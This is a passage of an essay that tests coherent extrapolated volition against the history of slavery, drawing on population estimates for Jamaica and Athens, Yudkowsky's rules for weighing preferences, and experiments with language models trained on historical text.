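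Schliesser also thinks that MacAskill, following Brown, neglects early critics of slavery who were not Quakers, such as Richard Baxter and Thomas Tryon. MacAskill wrote that if liberal thinkers came to oppose slavery independently, he would count that as strong evidence that liberal ideas made abolition likely. Baxter and Tryon are some evidence that people could come to oppose slavery by different routes, but they were English Christians like many of the Quakers, and Lay greatly admired Tryon.

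Brown has become more sympathetic to the idea that intellectual changes mattered. In the interview published as *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says he now gives more weight than he did in his book to new attitudes toward emotion and to attacks on the legal arguments for slavery, such as the claim that it spared prisoners of war. He also thinks Massachusetts might have banned slavery without the Revolution. But he still denies that modernization would have ended slavery naturally, and thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

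### What reflection could have done without the accidents

Even if Brown is right, the merchant might have rejected slavery on reflection. Brown emphasizes that many people who were horrified by the slave trade did nothing about it, much as Brown himself eats meat while thinking it indefensible. Most of the accidents in his account explain how disapproval became a movement that could win in Parliament. An extrapolated merchant only has to conclude that slavery should end, not organize a petition or defeat the sugar lobby.

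Wiblin suggested thinking of abolition as a series of filters. To use invented numbers, suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that someone would make a good case against slavery, a 50 per cent chance that most people would accept it if they thought it through, a 20 per cent chance that those who accepted it would organize, and a 50 per cent chance that they would then win. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the chance of abolition is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 4.5 per cent. An extrapolation depends only on the first two steps, so the chance that it leads most people to oppose slavery is 45 per cent. Even if abolition was very unlikely in history, most people could have been about as likely as not to support it on reflection.

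Conversely, even if abolition had been inevitable, that would not show that reflection led to it. Economic change might have guaranteed abolition, with slave-owners switching to machines while still believing that they had every right to own people.

Some of the accidents Brown describes may still matter to the extrapolation. If the quarrel with America only made people notice slavery and see that it was a choice, a procedure could do the same for a merchant in 1750. But if the quarrel also made opposition to slavery part of people's idea of a good person or a good nation, the merchant would start without that ideal. He would have to reach it from charity and natural liberty, as Woolman did, while still admiring Colston.

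## Whose values are extrapolated

CEV combines the wishes of many people, so a designer in 1750 would have to decide whether to count only the Bristol merchant or also the Africans he shipped to Jamaica. She could count the people with the power to build the AI, everyone in the territory it would govern, or everyone alive.

If she counted only the powerful, she would include sugar planters but not their slaves. William Beckford, who owned plantations in Jamaica, sat in Parliament and later became Lord Mayor of London. Burnard, Panza and Williamson (2017), in *The Social Implications of Sugar*, report that Lord North, prime minister during the American war, used to joke that Jamaican planters were the only masters he had to bow to. If she counted everyone in Jamaica, most of the people whose values she extrapolated would be slaves. If she counted everyone alive, she would add West African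 villagers who feared kidnappers, West African kings who sold captives, and hundreds of millions of people who had never heard of Jamaica.

### How many people there were

Sheridan (1983) estimates in *The Slave Trade to Jamaica, 1702-1808* that Jamaica had 115,000 enslaved people in 1750, up from 75,000 in 1730. The number of free people is less certain. Enslaved people made up more than 90 per cent of the population around 1774, according to Burnard and colleagues. If their share in 1750 was between 90 and 93 per cent, there were roughly 9,000 to 13,000 other people on the island.

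Most of these were white. The Jamaica Gleaner (2022) also mentions a few free black people, the Maroons (communities descended largely from escaped slaves) and a larger group of "coloured" people, who had both African and European ancestors. Burnard's *From "Little Better than Slaves" to "Cowskin Heroes"* finds that a considerable proportion of the white people were unfree before 1760, including many indentured servants.

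The numbers for Attica, the territory of Athens, are much less certain. Greek cities never counted their slaves, who paid no taxes and did not have to serve in the army, and Hansen (2006) thinks we will never know how many there were. Akrigg (2019) reviews the modern estimates in *Population Size 2*. The best-documented dates are 431 BC, just before war and plague killed many citizens, and the late fourth century.

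| Group in Attica | Estimates |
|---|---|
| Adult male citizens | 60,000 or more in 431 BC; 21,000 to about 30,000 in the late fourth century |
| Adult women in citizen families | No ancient count; probably about as many as the men |
| Everyone in citizen families | 100,000 to 120,000 in the late fourth century; perhaps twice as many in 431 BC |
| Resident foreigners and their families | Just under 30,000 to nearly 100,000 in 431 BC; about 40,000 in the late fourth century |
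| Enslaved people | 20,000 to 115,000 |

If we combine the late fourth-century figures for free people with the full range for slaves, slaves were between 11 and 45 per cent of the population. Some books imply a larger share. Watson (2010) quotes a textbook that gives 100,000 slaves, 50,000 citizens and 25,000 resident foreigners in 431 BC, counting only adult men.

### Strong minorities and weak majorities

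These numbers are less decisive under Yudkowsky's rule that a strong, clear preference in 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, muddled one in 60 per cent. He gave no formula, but a simple one that fits his example multiplies the number of people on each side by the average weight of their preference, which rises with its strength and falls with its muddle. The 10 per cent then balance the 60 per cent if their preference has six times the average weight.

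The enslaved people of Jamaica would not need this help to win their own freedom. They outnumbered everyone else by at least nine to one, so their opponents would have to care at least nine times as much to outweigh them, which is hard to believe. Burnard's *Violence in Jamaica* describes what Thomas Thistlewood saw when he arrived in 1750 to manage slaves. Men received up to 350 lashes, and a court hanged a man and had his hand cut off because he had drawn a knife on a white man.

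But the rule can help any determined 10 per cent, and slave-owners and their allies made up about that share of Jamaica's population. If the enslaved had weak or divided views on another question, such as whether planters could buy slaves from elsewhere in future, the owners might win.

The enslaved Jamaicans would also lose their majority if the designer counted Great Britain's roughly 7 million people, falling from over 90 per cent of the people counted to less than 2 per cent. If every Briton mildly favoured Jamaican slavery because they liked sugar, each enslaved Jamaican's preference would have to weigh about 60 times as much as a Briton's to balance the total. The real figure would be lower, since other colonies had slaves too and many Britons might change their minds on reflection.

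In Attica, the lowest estimate for slaves and the highest for citizen families give percentages close to Yudkowsky's. The 20,000 slaves would be 11 per cent of the population and the 120,000 members of citizen families 67 per cent, so each slave's preference would again have to weigh six times as much as a citizen's. With the highest estimate for slaves and the lowest for citizen families, slaves would outnumber members of citizen families, and their preferences would need no extra weight.

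Citizens' support for slavery would have depended partly on how many of them owned slaves. Athenian orators and comic playwrights usually assume that most citizens owned at least one. In a speech attributed to Lysias, a man pleading poverty complains that he cannot yet buy a slave to take over his trade. But Akrigg notes that a slave cost about 180 drachmas, possibly more than a labourer earned in a year, so many poor citizens may have owned none. Citizens who pitied slaves but thought the city needed them had the sort of muddled preference that the rule discounts. Resident foreigners might have supported or opposed slavery, because some were former slaves and others owned workshops full of slaves.

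Counting everyone alive at the time would not clearly help the slaves of Attica. It would include their relatives in Thrace, who might want them back, but Herodotus reports that Thracians sold their own children for export. It would also include many other societies that kept slaves.

For women's rights, how the rule weighs preferences could matter more than how many people hold them. Suppose that Attica's citizen families had 30,000 adult women and 30,000 adult men. If 29 per cent of the women strongly and clearly preferred equal votes, and everyone else in these families had weak, muddled preferences against equal votes, the two sides would balance. Women in Jamaica would be outnumbered from the start. In records from the later eighteenth century, Sheridan found about nine males for every five females on slave ships to the island, and men greatly outnumbered women among white people too.

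### What changed when Yudkowsky withdrew the rule

Later in the same 2004 paper, Yudkowsky takes his rules about coherence and influence out of the initial design because they might create too much inertia. If the programmers' first procedure was poor, people should be able to replace it entirely, and rules that always forced a compromise would make this difficult. He now sees them as rules people might choose for a world run by CEV, and would keep them in the initial design only if they didn't obstruct such changes.

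An enslaved minority could not rely on the rule to protect it. If Attica had only 20,000 slaves, the citizens might win the first round easily and design a second procedure that counted only citizens. In Jamaica, the same power to rewrite the procedure would favour the enslaved majority.

In his later article, Yudkowsky again says that a few people with a strong preference might counterbalance many with a weak one. He refers to Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which each faction has limited influence and can use much of it on the issue it cares about most. For example, a small minority who strongly opposed cruelty to animals could prevent it if most other people had little desire to hurt animals.

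But a note Yudkowsky added in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg, shows how a minority could abuse this power. Suppose that if negotiations fail, a lottery makes one random person dictator. One per cent of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. They would be better off giving the 1 per cent all the resources in return for a promise not to hurt them. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to start negotiations from such a lottery. Giving extra influence to strong preferences can protect slaves, but also owners who care most about mastery.

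### Wanting to be free and opposing slavery

Extrapolating the values of enslaved people along with everyone else's doesn't guarantee a result that favors abolition. Hardly anyone wants to be a slave, but a person can want freedom for himself and still want to own others.

Many freed slaves in Rome owned slaves. Pliny the Elder records that Gaius Caecilius Isidorus, a freedman, left 4,116 slaves when he died in 8 BC. Freedmen often reserved places in their tombs for their own former slaves. Some people owned slaves while they were still slaves. Sixteen of the slaves who served Musicus Scurranus, himself a slave of the emperor Tiberius, put up a memorial to him. The historian Keith Bradley argued in *Slavery and Rebellion in the Roman World* (1989) that even the great slave revolts did not aim to abolish slavery. According to the ancient historian Diodorus, the leader of one revolt in Sicily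 made himself king and put captured armourers to work in chains.

Jamaica provides similar evidence. In 1833, some of the island's 42,300 free black and coloured people owned about 70,000 slaves between them, more than a fifth of the total (Bertram 2017, *Jamaica's black and coloured slave owners*). Some had inherited property from white fathers, though the island's assembly restricted such inheritances in 1761 (A Parcel of Ribbons, *Blocking Legacies to Negroes and Mulattoes*). The Maroons, who had won their own freedom by fighting the British, agreed in treaties of 1739 to return runaways. Edward Long, a planter, claimed that the rebels of 1760 meant to enslave any black people who refused to join them, but he defended slavery and had good reason to discredit the rebels.

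The example of freed Romans shows that experiencing slavery does not always make people abolitionists, but it is weaker evidence about what enslaved people would want on reflection. Freed Romans lived in a society where owning slaves was a normal way to run a household or business, and few had any reason to think slavery could end. They were also not typical of enslaved people, because masters chose whom to free and probably favoured those who had done well under slavery.

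Self-interest alone might also free everyone in Jamaica, if each of the 115,000 slaves wants only his or her own freedom and the procedure grants all of these wishes. But these wishes would not protect anyone the procedure hadn't counted, such as captives brought to the island later. Yudkowsky considers a modern version of this problem, in which most people would happily legalize the ownership of artificial sapient beings as long as they themselves were among the owners.

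### Cohen's argument

The philosopher Joshua Cohen gave a reason to think that slaves' interests count against slavery even if few slaves oppose it on principle. In *The Arc of the Moral Universe* (1997), he argued that the injustice of slavery helped to end it. In his view, slavery is unjust because it conflicts so severely with slaves' basic interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity that they could not reasonably have agreed to it. The same conflict makes slavery harder to sustain, because slaves resist and owners have to pay for force and supervision. This puts slavery at a disadvantage against arrangements that serve people's interests better. Cohen thought that moral opposition to the injustice also contributed to abolition.

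Roman freedmen who owned slaves do not refute this argument. A freedman who bought a slave gave another person the same reasons to resist that he had once had. The argument is also compatible with slavery's long history, since Cohen claimed only that slavery's injustice contributed to its end, not that it had to end quickly.

But the resistance he describes weakens slavery mainly by making it costly, and a powerful AI could guard slaves cheaply. If Athenian engineers switched on such an AI, running away and working slowly might no longer put much pressure on owners. The slaves' interests would then matter mainly if the procedure counted the slaves or if the people it did count cared about them.

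### The problem with counting everyone equally

A designer who gives a slave's wishes the same weight as his owner's has made an egalitarian judgment before running the procedure. An Athenian could object to this, as he could to Kitcher's ideal conversation. But if the designer counts only citizens, they may decide to exclude everyone else, and the AI could make the exclusion permanent.

As with the merchant's religion, she can run the procedure once on the citizens and once on everyone in Attica. If only the larger population rejects slavery, the result depends on counting the slaves, and she needs a separate reason for counting them.

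Yudkowsky wanted to count all living humans because he thought programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else, and because he wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's design. In the later article, he added that everyone alive is a natural Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without further argument because it stands out. He would leave out animals and the dead because the living could still choose to consider the interests of both, and because neither group can withdraw its support from the project.

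Like the dead, babies and uncontacted tribes can't withdraw their support, but Yudkowsky would include them. He thought it much worse to ignore powerless living people than to ignore the dead, partly because the living would have to live in the resulting future. He also thought that relatives might be offended, and that leaving anyone out would complicate the boundary.

Athenian slaves had a little more power than babies. Thucydides says that more than 20,000 fled during the later part of the Peloponnesian War, though Akrigg doubts that anyone could have counted them. But slaves probably could not have stopped citizens from building an AI, so the wish to avoid a fight gives the engineers only a weak reason to include them. The better reason is that ignoring people who must live with the result would be unfair. An engineer who accepted this would already have given up part of the usual Athenian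 view of slaves. Including everyone alive would also not have been an obvious choice in Athens, where citizens were used to making the city's decisions by themselves.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's article denied that equal weight for everyone alive was an obvious choice even today. Others might want to weight people by their current influence, or to include everyone who has ever lived. If the aim was to prevent conflict, he thought it would be more natural to give each person enough influence that they had no reason to obstruct the project. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators. In Athens, his suggestion would leave slaves with almost no influence, because they could do little to obstruct the project.

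*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* proposes extrapolating only part of humankind. A modern designer might choose people who are unusually kind or wise, but Athenian engineers would choose by Athenian standards, and might well think first of men like Aristotle. Yudkowsky had already objected to this kind of selection in 2004. He thought programmers who wrote their own criteria of wisdom and kindness into the search for leaders would be taking over the world by proxy. He also thought that even the best people might not be good enough without extrapolation, and he saw no reason to extrapolate only them.

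Including everyone at the start doesn't guarantee that everyone keeps a vote. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80 per cent of humanity formed one coherent group and 20 per cent another, the 80 per cent might vote to disenfranchise the rest. He called this "a real possibility" but would not add a rule against it, just as he would not write in inalienable rights. On the lowest estimates, slaves made up less than 20 per cent of Attica's population, so they could be outvoted in the same way.

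One possible remedy is the vote he later proposed for the project's extrapolated contributors. If they reject the first result, the AI runs the extrapolation again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would disregard other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The second run would probably exclude the coherent slaveholder's desire to command. But the contributors in Athens would mostly be citizens, and if their extrapolated selves were content to disenfranchise the slaves, the AI would never run it again.

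## Experiments with language models trained on historical text

A historical language model is one trained or tuned only on text from a past period. It might serve as a partial substitute for people of that period, such as Athenian citizens or Bristol merchants, who can no longer be given arguments and asked what they conclude. If the model's answers to moral questions resemble the ones they would have given, an experimenter could apply an idealization procedure to the model and compare its answers before and after.

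Suppose a researcher trains a model on English text written before 1750. She first asks it moral questions in several wordings to check that it doesn't already condemn slavery, which would make it useless for the test. Then she gives it a written script. The script might imitate CEV's "knew more" clause by describing conditions on slave ships. It might imitate "thought faster" by telling the model to list conflicts among its answers and revise them until they stop changing. Finally, she repeats the original questions. This would be a crude version of the 2015 suggestion to run CEV on historical values.

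### ProgressGym

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the first large attempt to study changing values with models of this kind in *ProgressGym*. They worried that AI systems trained on present-day preferences would reinforce present-day moral errors, and wanted algorithms that could learn from history how morals improve. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it in English, and sorted it by century. They then further trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on each of the nine centuries' text, one with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and one with 70 billion. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of each century.

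To measure values, they expanded a set of 1,868 questions from existing tests of moral choices and worldviews to 5,104. They condensed each model's answers into 19 numbers, such as how likely it was to choose honesty over another moral rule, or how much weight it gave to group loyalty. They then compared models by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions and falls as the proportions diverge.

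The models supply the data for three tasks. In the first, an AI receives the preferences of one century after another and has to match each. In the second, it receives the same information but is scored on how closely it matches the values of later centuries. The third simulates feedback between people and AI. A stand-in for the population learns from both the next century's model and the AI's answers, and the score depends on how close the stand-in comes to the values of later centuries.

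Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of method. One retrains the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive, and the other predicts future preferences and trains the AI on those. The simpler version of the second method extends a straight line through the two most recent centuries' preferences. If the eighteenth-century model prefers answer A (coded −1) and the nineteenth-century model prefers B (+1), the line gives 2 × 1 − (−1) = 3 for the twentieth century, so the training data include the preference for B three times. A more elaborate version fits a curve through three centuries and predicts preferences two centuries ahead.

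They combined these methods with two standard ways of training a model on preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first builds a separate model of what people prefer, while direct preference optimization (DPO) skips this step. The scores below are from DPO and, for the first two tasks, from the versions in which each round of training built on the last.

| Method | Matching current values (maximum 8) | Predicting later values (maximum 45) | Feedback (maximum 45) |
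|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on current values | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Straight-line prediction | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Curve through three centuries | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Under DPO, trying to predict the future gave no advantage on the prediction task. Under RLHF, the best score on that task was 29.49 with the curve and 23.25 with retraining, but the RLHF results were erratic. One combination scored 0.58 out of 8 on the first task, probably because repeated training had made the model worse at following instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

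The high scores are also less impressive than they look, because on some groups of questions the models of all nine centuries gave similar answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality may have been fairly stable, but they acknowledge that the models capture historical values poorly. All 18 models began as Llama 3, which had already learned from a vast amount of modern text. Another modern model cleaned the historical documents and modernized their English. Asked about God and the king, the thirteenth-century model answered that in many monarchies people consider the king to be appointed by God. This is how a modern encyclopedia describes medieval kingship, and a medieval subject is unlikely to have put it that way.

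Qiu and colleagues later trained a second set of models to capture the past better. Nobody seems to have reported new results on the three tasks since.

### Predicting values is different from extrapolating them

A perfect score on the prediction task would not show that a method could pass the historical test. The task measures how closely a method's output matches the values of later centuries, whatever caused values to change, so a method could succeed by predicting conquests, religious revivals or the rise of eugenics. The straight-line method only extends past trends, which is not what Yudkowsky meant by CEV.

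In a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposed using a model trained on text up to 2019 to test forecasting methods, since the experimenter can compare its predictions with what happened next. Experimenters cannot check a model's predictions about reflection in this way, because nobody knows what Londoners of 1750 would have concluded after a century of thinking.

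Qiu and colleagues also recognize that extending a trend can strengthen a moral idea people already hold but can't easily produce a new one, and that new concepts seem to have driven much of past moral change. They suggest that AI systems could instead help with moral philosophy. They did not try this on their eighteenth-century models, though doing so would be much closer to the historical test.

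### Models trained only on old text

One way to keep modern values out of a model is to train it from scratch on old text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) gives some reason to think this is necessary. Showing a modern model examples of period prose did not make it imitate the style convincingly. Fine-tuning produced imitations that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell them from real historical writing.

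Several groups have trained language models on historical text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained talkie, the largest in the table below, on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens and compared it with other models on standard tests (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). One of the tests, the harder part of a set of school science questions, is multiple choice, and guessing would get about 25 per cent right.

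| Model | Date of training text | Parameters | Science questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.3 billion | 22.9% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 22.0% |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern, for comparison) | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

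Economic historians have also built Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, using 80 billion tokens.

These models reproduce attitudes of their periods. *TimeCapsule* (2026) examines a Victorian model in which the word "progress" lies close to "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", whereas in a modern model it lies close to "improvement" and "invention". *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", the smaller model continued with the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness.

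But none of the English models in the table can test whether reflection would lead to abolition, because their training text runs past the end of slavery in both the British Empire and the United States. They would be better suited to testing whether reflection would lead to equal rights. In 1913, for example, women could vote in national elections in only a few countries.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring how often these models stop expressing their period's views, such as support for slavery, after argument or reflection.

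### Conversations between talkie and people today

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking with talkie would weaken the common belief that people used to be more moral than they are now. They measured changes in the participants rather than in the model. They randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to talk with either talkie (121 people) or GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model (119 people).

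Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago. After a short chat with their model, they predicted how it would judge four situations and what reason it would give. One situation was a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could already support the household. Participants had up to three attempts at each prediction, with feedback, then chatted with the model again and repeated the ratings.

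The talkie group's average rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while the GPT-5.5 group's fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings of people today did not change significantly in either group. Before the conversation, the talkie group rated people today 0.80 points below people of a century ago, and afterwards 0.07 points above them. The GPT-5.5 group rated people today 0.61 points below before the conversation and 0.54 points below afterwards. The gap changed by 0.79 points more in the talkie group than in the GPT-5.5 group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15).

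Participants who talked with talkie were also more likely to say that the conversation had changed how they saw the past and present, but there was little sign that it made them reconsider their own values. The study measured these effects only minutes after the conversation, and the two models differ in size and style as well as dates. Participants knew which kind of model they were talking with.

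Some of the preparation for the experiment matters more for the historical test than the main result. Yakura and colleagues chose 12 contested moral questions, and talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposing answers to ten of them. On interracial marriage, talkie answered that "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". They could compare talkie's usual answer with old Gallup polls on eight of the questions, and it matched the majority view on five. This is weak support for treating talkie as a stand-in for people of 1930, especially since the polls all date from after its cutoff.

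The researchers also had trouble getting the model to reason. When they told it to avoid circular arguments, it copied words from the instruction into its answers and kept arguing in circles. A script of reflection prompts needs a model that reasons better than this one.

In the free conversations, participants often challenged talkie's reasoning. Some pointed out that it endorsed equality in general but judged particular groups unequally. An idealization procedure would involve challenging the same kind of inconsistency, but the researchers did not test whether talkie's judgments changed when participants challenged them.

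### How far a model can stand in for a society

A model can learn only from texts that survive, and Yakura and colleagues note that these overrepresent literate people with ties to institutions. Men wrote most of the books of 1750, and very few enslaved people published anything. Training on these books therefore resembles extrapolating mainly the values of the powerful. The psychologist Michael Varnum suggested to Scientific American that researchers could weight a model's responses to allow for such bias, or compare them with other historical evidence. Weighting can give more influence to views that rarely appear in the texts, but it can't recover the views of people who left no writing.

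A model also blends the views of the many authors in its training text. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* compares using talkie to talking with a simulated collectivity rather than a single person. An answer about slavery might combine a planter's premises with a Quaker's conclusion, or switch from one author's view to the other's when the experimenter rewords the question. If the answer changes after reflection, the model may only have switched between authors' opinions in the same way.

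Text from after the cutoff can also get into the training data. TimeCapsuleLLM's output sometimes includes the phrase "Digitized by Google". Levine and colleagues found that an earlier version of talkie could list Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws, and that the current version has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations. In the historical test, the most harmful leak might be a modern editor's explanation, in the introduction to a slave-owner's letters, of how later generations came to condemn him.

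Luo and colleagues check for leaks of later text by measuring the probability a model assigns to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Descriptions of events after the model's cutoff should be less probable, and in the historical models they are. This is a good check for facts such as the name of a president, but it is less likely to detect a modern attitude, which isn't tied to a particular date.

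Modern values can also enter when researchers tune a model to hold conversations. Levine and colleagues used one of Anthropic's Claude models to grade talkie's answers and another to generate conversations with it. They acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour, and report that a smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles after the tuning. A model that picks up a modern format this way might also pick up modern ideas of a decent answer. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by building every answer in their tuning data from the words of a passage written before 1913, though a Claude model still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples.

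A model trained on no modern text might still agree with an argument merely because agreement is a likely next line in the conversation. Huang (2024), in *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, found that modern models could be persuaded in morally charged scenarios, and that success depended partly on the model and the length of the conversation. Historical text may also encourage agreement. For example, one version of TypewriterLM's tuning data includes dialogues from catechisms, in which the pupil is expected to give the approved answer.

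Asking a model to reflect alone would avoid pressure from the other speaker, but it might strengthen the original view. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a bias consistent with a model's other outputs creates no conflict that would prompt a revision. A model trained on text from a society that ranked people in every part of life could therefore still endorse that ranking after reflection, like a slaveholder whose other beliefs are consistent with slavery.

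The shortage of old text may be the hardest problem to solve. Early English Books Online, an archive of mostly sixteenth- and seventeenth-century books, supplied ProgressGym with about 7 billion characters, or roughly 1.2 billion words. That is less than 1 per cent of the text used for talkie. Even if books from the next fifty years doubled the total, it would still be smaller than the 3.1-billion-word corpus behind the Polish models. The larger of those models, in a passage about population, put the number of foreign Jews in a province at 700,000 and, three lines later, the total at only 82,000. If a model trained on text up to 1750 were no better than this, its failure to reject slavery might only mean that it could not follow the argument.

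This method cannot be used for ancient Athens because at most a few million words of Greek writing survive from before 400 BC. An experimenter would have to adapt a modern model, which would retain some modern values.

### Designing a fair trial

A first trial could use talkie or TypewriterLM to test a question that was still contested at the model's training cutoff, such as women's right to vote or racial equality. A test on slavery would have to wait until there is a capable model with an earlier cutoff. The same design would work for both tests.

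Before running the experiment, the experimenter should publish the script, the questions, the readings, the number of script versions she will try, and the rule for deciding whether the final answers support equal rights. If she needs to practise, she can develop the script on one period and save another for the real trial. People who want opposite results could choose the readings, with each side getting the same number of words.

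She should then check whether the model already supports equal rights before the script begins. If it does, the trial can't show that reflection produced that view. She should also test whether the model can follow an argument at all, using questions on which people of its period had no strong feelings, such as who owns a disputed field. If it can't work those out, it is unlikely to reason well about who should vote.

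To separate persuasion from compliance, a researcher could replace the good arguments in the script with irrelevant text that is as long and as confidently worded. If the share of answers in favour of votes for women rises from 10 to 70 per cent with the real arguments and from 10 to 60 per cent with the irrelevant text, at most 10 points of the change reflect the content of the arguments. The researcher should also run one version with arguments only for the period's view and another with arguments only against it. If the model's answers always agree with whichever side it was given, they don't depend on how good the arguments are. Indirect questions would also help, because a model that answers that women should vote might still limit the vote to men when asked to draft rules for a new town council.

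Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin" of talkie, which has the same design but was trained on text from the modern web, and it makes a useful comparison. If the script leads the twin to reject equal rights as easily as it leads talkie to accept them, the script is probably too forceful to reveal much about either period.

The order of the arguments should also be tested. Five texts can be arranged in 120 orders, few enough to run them all, and ten runs of each would give 1,200 results. If the model supports equal rights in 95 per cent of runs, the order makes little difference. If it does so only when a particular text comes first, an average across all the orders would not show that.

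Scorers should not know which period or script produced an answer. Old-fashioned prose would reveal the period, so someone who doesn't know the purpose of the trial should first rewrite the answers in plain modern English and remove names and dates. A second person should check that the rewriting has not made the views more modern. The scorers would then receive a mix of answers from several periods, from both before and after reflection. Asking them to guess each answer's period would show whether it was still recognizable.

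Control cases should go through the same process. Eugenics would be a convenient one for talkie, whose training text runs to 1930.

Finally, all 1,200 runs come from one model, so an accident of its training could affect every run. The experimenter should train several models on different samples of the period's text and repeat the trial on each. She should also include a society with a separate written tradition. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with its own knowledge cutoff, which might eventually make that possible.
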